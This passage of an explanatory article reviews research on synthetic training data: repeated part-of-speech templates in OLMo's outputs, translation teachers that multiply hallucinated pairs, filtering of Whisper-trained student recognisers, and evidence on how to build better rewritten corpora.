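The first three texts all follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun. Suppose a template is any run of six part-of-speech tags that occurs at least three times. The seven-tag pattern contains two such runs, one starting at the first word and one at the second, so each of these texts contains two templates. The fourth contains none. The template rate is the share of texts with at least one template, here 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. The number of templates per word is 6 ÷ 28, or about 0.21.

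Shaib and colleagues found at least one six-tag template in 97% of the film review summaries written by OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and in 46% of those written by people. Longer texts have more room for templates, though, and the rates per word were almost identical, at 0.041 for the model and 0.040 for people. For news summaries, the model's rate per word was still about twice as high, at 0.025 against 0.013, so length cannot explain all of the difference.

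Shaib and colleagues then looked for the source of OLMo's templates in a sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma, its pretraining corpus. About 75% of the templates were among the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in the sample, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. By its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, the model had also learned to predict text that fits the templates. They conclude that the model learned most of the templates in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning.

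That is probably right, but the comparison overstates the link. They chose templates that were frequent in the model's output, and a sequence that is frequent in one large body of English is likely to be frequent in another. The random sequences were not chosen for their frequency. Searching Dolma for the templates in the human summaries would give a fairer comparison.

In a more specific test, OLMo received the first 50 tokens of passages that occur very often in Dolma. It continued 5.3% of them word for word, and 6.4% with the same sequence of parts of speech. The difference includes passages where OLMo changed only some words or numbers. For example, one passage gives the average industrial rent in a place called Peterson as $5.94 per square foot, and $5.63 for "Class B" buildings. OLMo reproduced the wording but gave $13.92 for both and changed the class to A. It had memorised the template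 and filled in the slots, although nobody checked whether $13.92 came from a similar page about somewhere else.

Prompts used to generate synthetic data lead to more templates in a model's output. When Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the prompts behind Cosmopedia, a synthetic corpus of textbooks and stories, 99.1% of its answers contained a template, compared with 82.6% when it continued extracts from Dolma. The difference per word was small, at 0.014 templates against 0.012.

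This method can detect a repeated frame but not a false value inside it, because "Firstname" and a real author's first name would normally both count as proper nouns.

### Translations that multiply errors

Machine translation provides the clearest figures on how a teacher model's errors enter the next model's data. Raunak and colleagues trained models with and without wrong sentence pairs, then used them as teachers in two common ways.

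In distillation, the teacher retranslates the German sentences from the original 160,000 good pairs, and a student learns from those translations instead of the human ones. In back-translation, the teacher translates a million new English sentences into German, and a student learns to translate that German back into the original English.

A program estimated the number of hallucinations because there were too many translations to check by hand. It compared the meaning of each translation with its source and kept the 1% that matched worst. It then counted those that looped or that the teacher had given for more than one source sentence. It found 41 in the original human translations.

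| Wrong pairs in the teacher's training data | Distillation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | not given |
| All different | 119 | 5,009 |
| Repeated target | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated source | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated pair | 136 | 12 |

Even the teacher with no added errors nearly tripled the count. The teacher that had seen 21 stock translations attached to thousands of unrelated sentences raised it to 688, which is 17 times the original figure but only 0.4% of the pairs.

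The back-translation figure for this teacher is probably much too low, because the program checked only the worst 1% of a million sentences and so could count at most 10,000. Before applying that limit, it had found 176,184 translations that the teacher used for more than one English sentence. Some of those may be correct translations of similar sentences, but the teacher trained on errors that were all different produced only 7,592 such translations.

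The large differences in the last column may also reflect the source of the million English sentences, which come from the same family of datasets as the wrong pairs. The training data of the two teachers with high counts included thousands of different sentences from that family with wrong translations, while that of the other two included only 21. A teacher that does well on familiar text may therefore fail on the new text that a developer wants it to process.

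Raunak and colleagues showed that the errors multiply in the training set, but they did not train any students on this data to test whether a student repeats them. In back-translation, the stock sentences would be the student's input rather than its output. Their earlier experiment suggests that a student would then loop when given one of those sentences, but might translate others normally.

### Students of Whisper

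Developers of speech recognisers use the same approach. They run Whisper on recordings and train a student model on the transcripts. They know that Whisper can invent captions, so they first filter out transcripts that look wrong. The smaller recogniser Distil-Whisper and the Japanese recogniser Kotoba-Whisper were both trained this way. NVIDIA's Granary, a corpus in 25 European languages, has a separate filtering stage for hallucinations.

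Zolkepli argues that this filtering "deletes the evidence and keeps the behaviour". If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter discards both the phrase and the recording, so the student never trains on that music paired with an empty transcript, which would teach it to write nothing.

Developers also tend to cut recordings down to the parts with speech. Zolkepli searched for clips on which Whisper looped or wrote words when nobody was speaking. Such clips made up 54.7% of those from AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube sounds, but 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech. The two collections also differ in background noise, but a student model trained on GigaSpeech would clearly hear few examples of silence.

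The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested only OpenAI's Whisper models and fine-tuned versions of them, not any of these student models. The argument also fits some students better than others. Zolkepli reports that the developers of Canary-1B-v2, a recogniser trained on Granary, added non-speech audio to reduce hallucinations, so it did receive examples of silence.

Filtering should also affect what text a student model hallucinates. A student trained from scratch on data that never pairs "thank you for watching" with music is less likely to produce the phrase over music, though it may still produce other text. A student initialized with some of Whisper's parameters could still produce the phrase despite the filtering. Running the students and their teacher on the same silent clips would show whether the students share the teacher's stock phrases, its tendency to produce text during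 silence, or both.

### Better synthetic data

Well-made synthetic text improves models considerably, so these problems are not a good reason to avoid it. Niklaus and colleagues had SmolLM2 rewrite web pages to produce FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens. Models trained on its tables, mixed with good web text, scored 17.18, compared with 13.77 for models trained on DCLM alone. Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. A model trained on good web text scored 11.82, and replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 12.99.

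*BeyondWeb* reports a similar benefit for a model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 63.7% accuracy on 14 tests when trained with 40% synthetic text, compared with 56.6% when trained on RedPajama alone. Some of the gain may come from better source pages, because DatologyAI rewrote a carefully selected part of DCLM, while RedPajama had little filtering. DatologyAI sells data preparation, but its results agree with those of Niklaus and colleagues, who released their data and prompts.

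Generating synthetic data from real documents seems wise. When *BeyondWeb* compared methods on a small model, teacher-written summaries of real pages gave 46.7% accuracy, almost the same as the 47.1% from Cosmopedia, which required a larger teacher and a curated list of topics. A teacher working from a page also has less need to invent names and figures, and a program can compare its output with the page. But this only protects against invented values, so a developer would still have to remove sample pages before rewriting, while their labels are intact.

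Mixing in ordinary web text helps too, though researchers disagree about how much to use. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that rewritten text alone trained models no faster than web text, whereas a mixture with one-third rewritten text could be five to ten times faster. It recommends about 30% rewritten text, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80%. Both could be right, because Niklaus and colleagues measured test results after a fixed amount of training, while the other study measured how quickly a model learned to predict text.

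Varying the prompts is an easy precaution against repeated openings, though the evidence for template collapse is weak. A developer can write several versions of each prompt, avoid dictating the first line, and count the most common openings before training. A program can also search the answers for every slot in the prompt, such as "[first question]" in one NVIDIA prompt, and for markers like "No input".

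Those searches would not catch Alpaca's headline about NASA, which contains no placeholder. To catch it, a program would have to check the input, for example by flagging any task that asks about an article but supplies only a web address. The prompt should also let the teacher reject a page. For example, a request for a maths problem could permit the answer "unsuitable", and the developer could then discard any page that receives that answer.

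Correct blanks need more care, because the student should learn from them. Fine-tuned versions of Whisper did best when their training data included both silence and recordings of people actually saying the same stock phrases. The equivalent for a text model would be two versions of the headline task, one with the article and a headline, and one with the article missing and a response that asks for it. A student trained only on the second version might learn to ask for articles it already has.

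Synthetic text also returns to the web, where crawlers collect it for later corpora. Hugging Face's *The Synthetic Data Playbook* argues that fears of "model collapse", a steady decline over generations of models, come from experiments in which models train repeatedly on their own output without any new human text. Hugging Face also reports no decline in quality from the AI-written pages already in FineWeb. This is reassuring about general ability, but it doesn't show whether models trained on those pages invent more values. The pages are also harder to check once they have been crawled, because a crawler normally saves the finished text without the prompt or source document.
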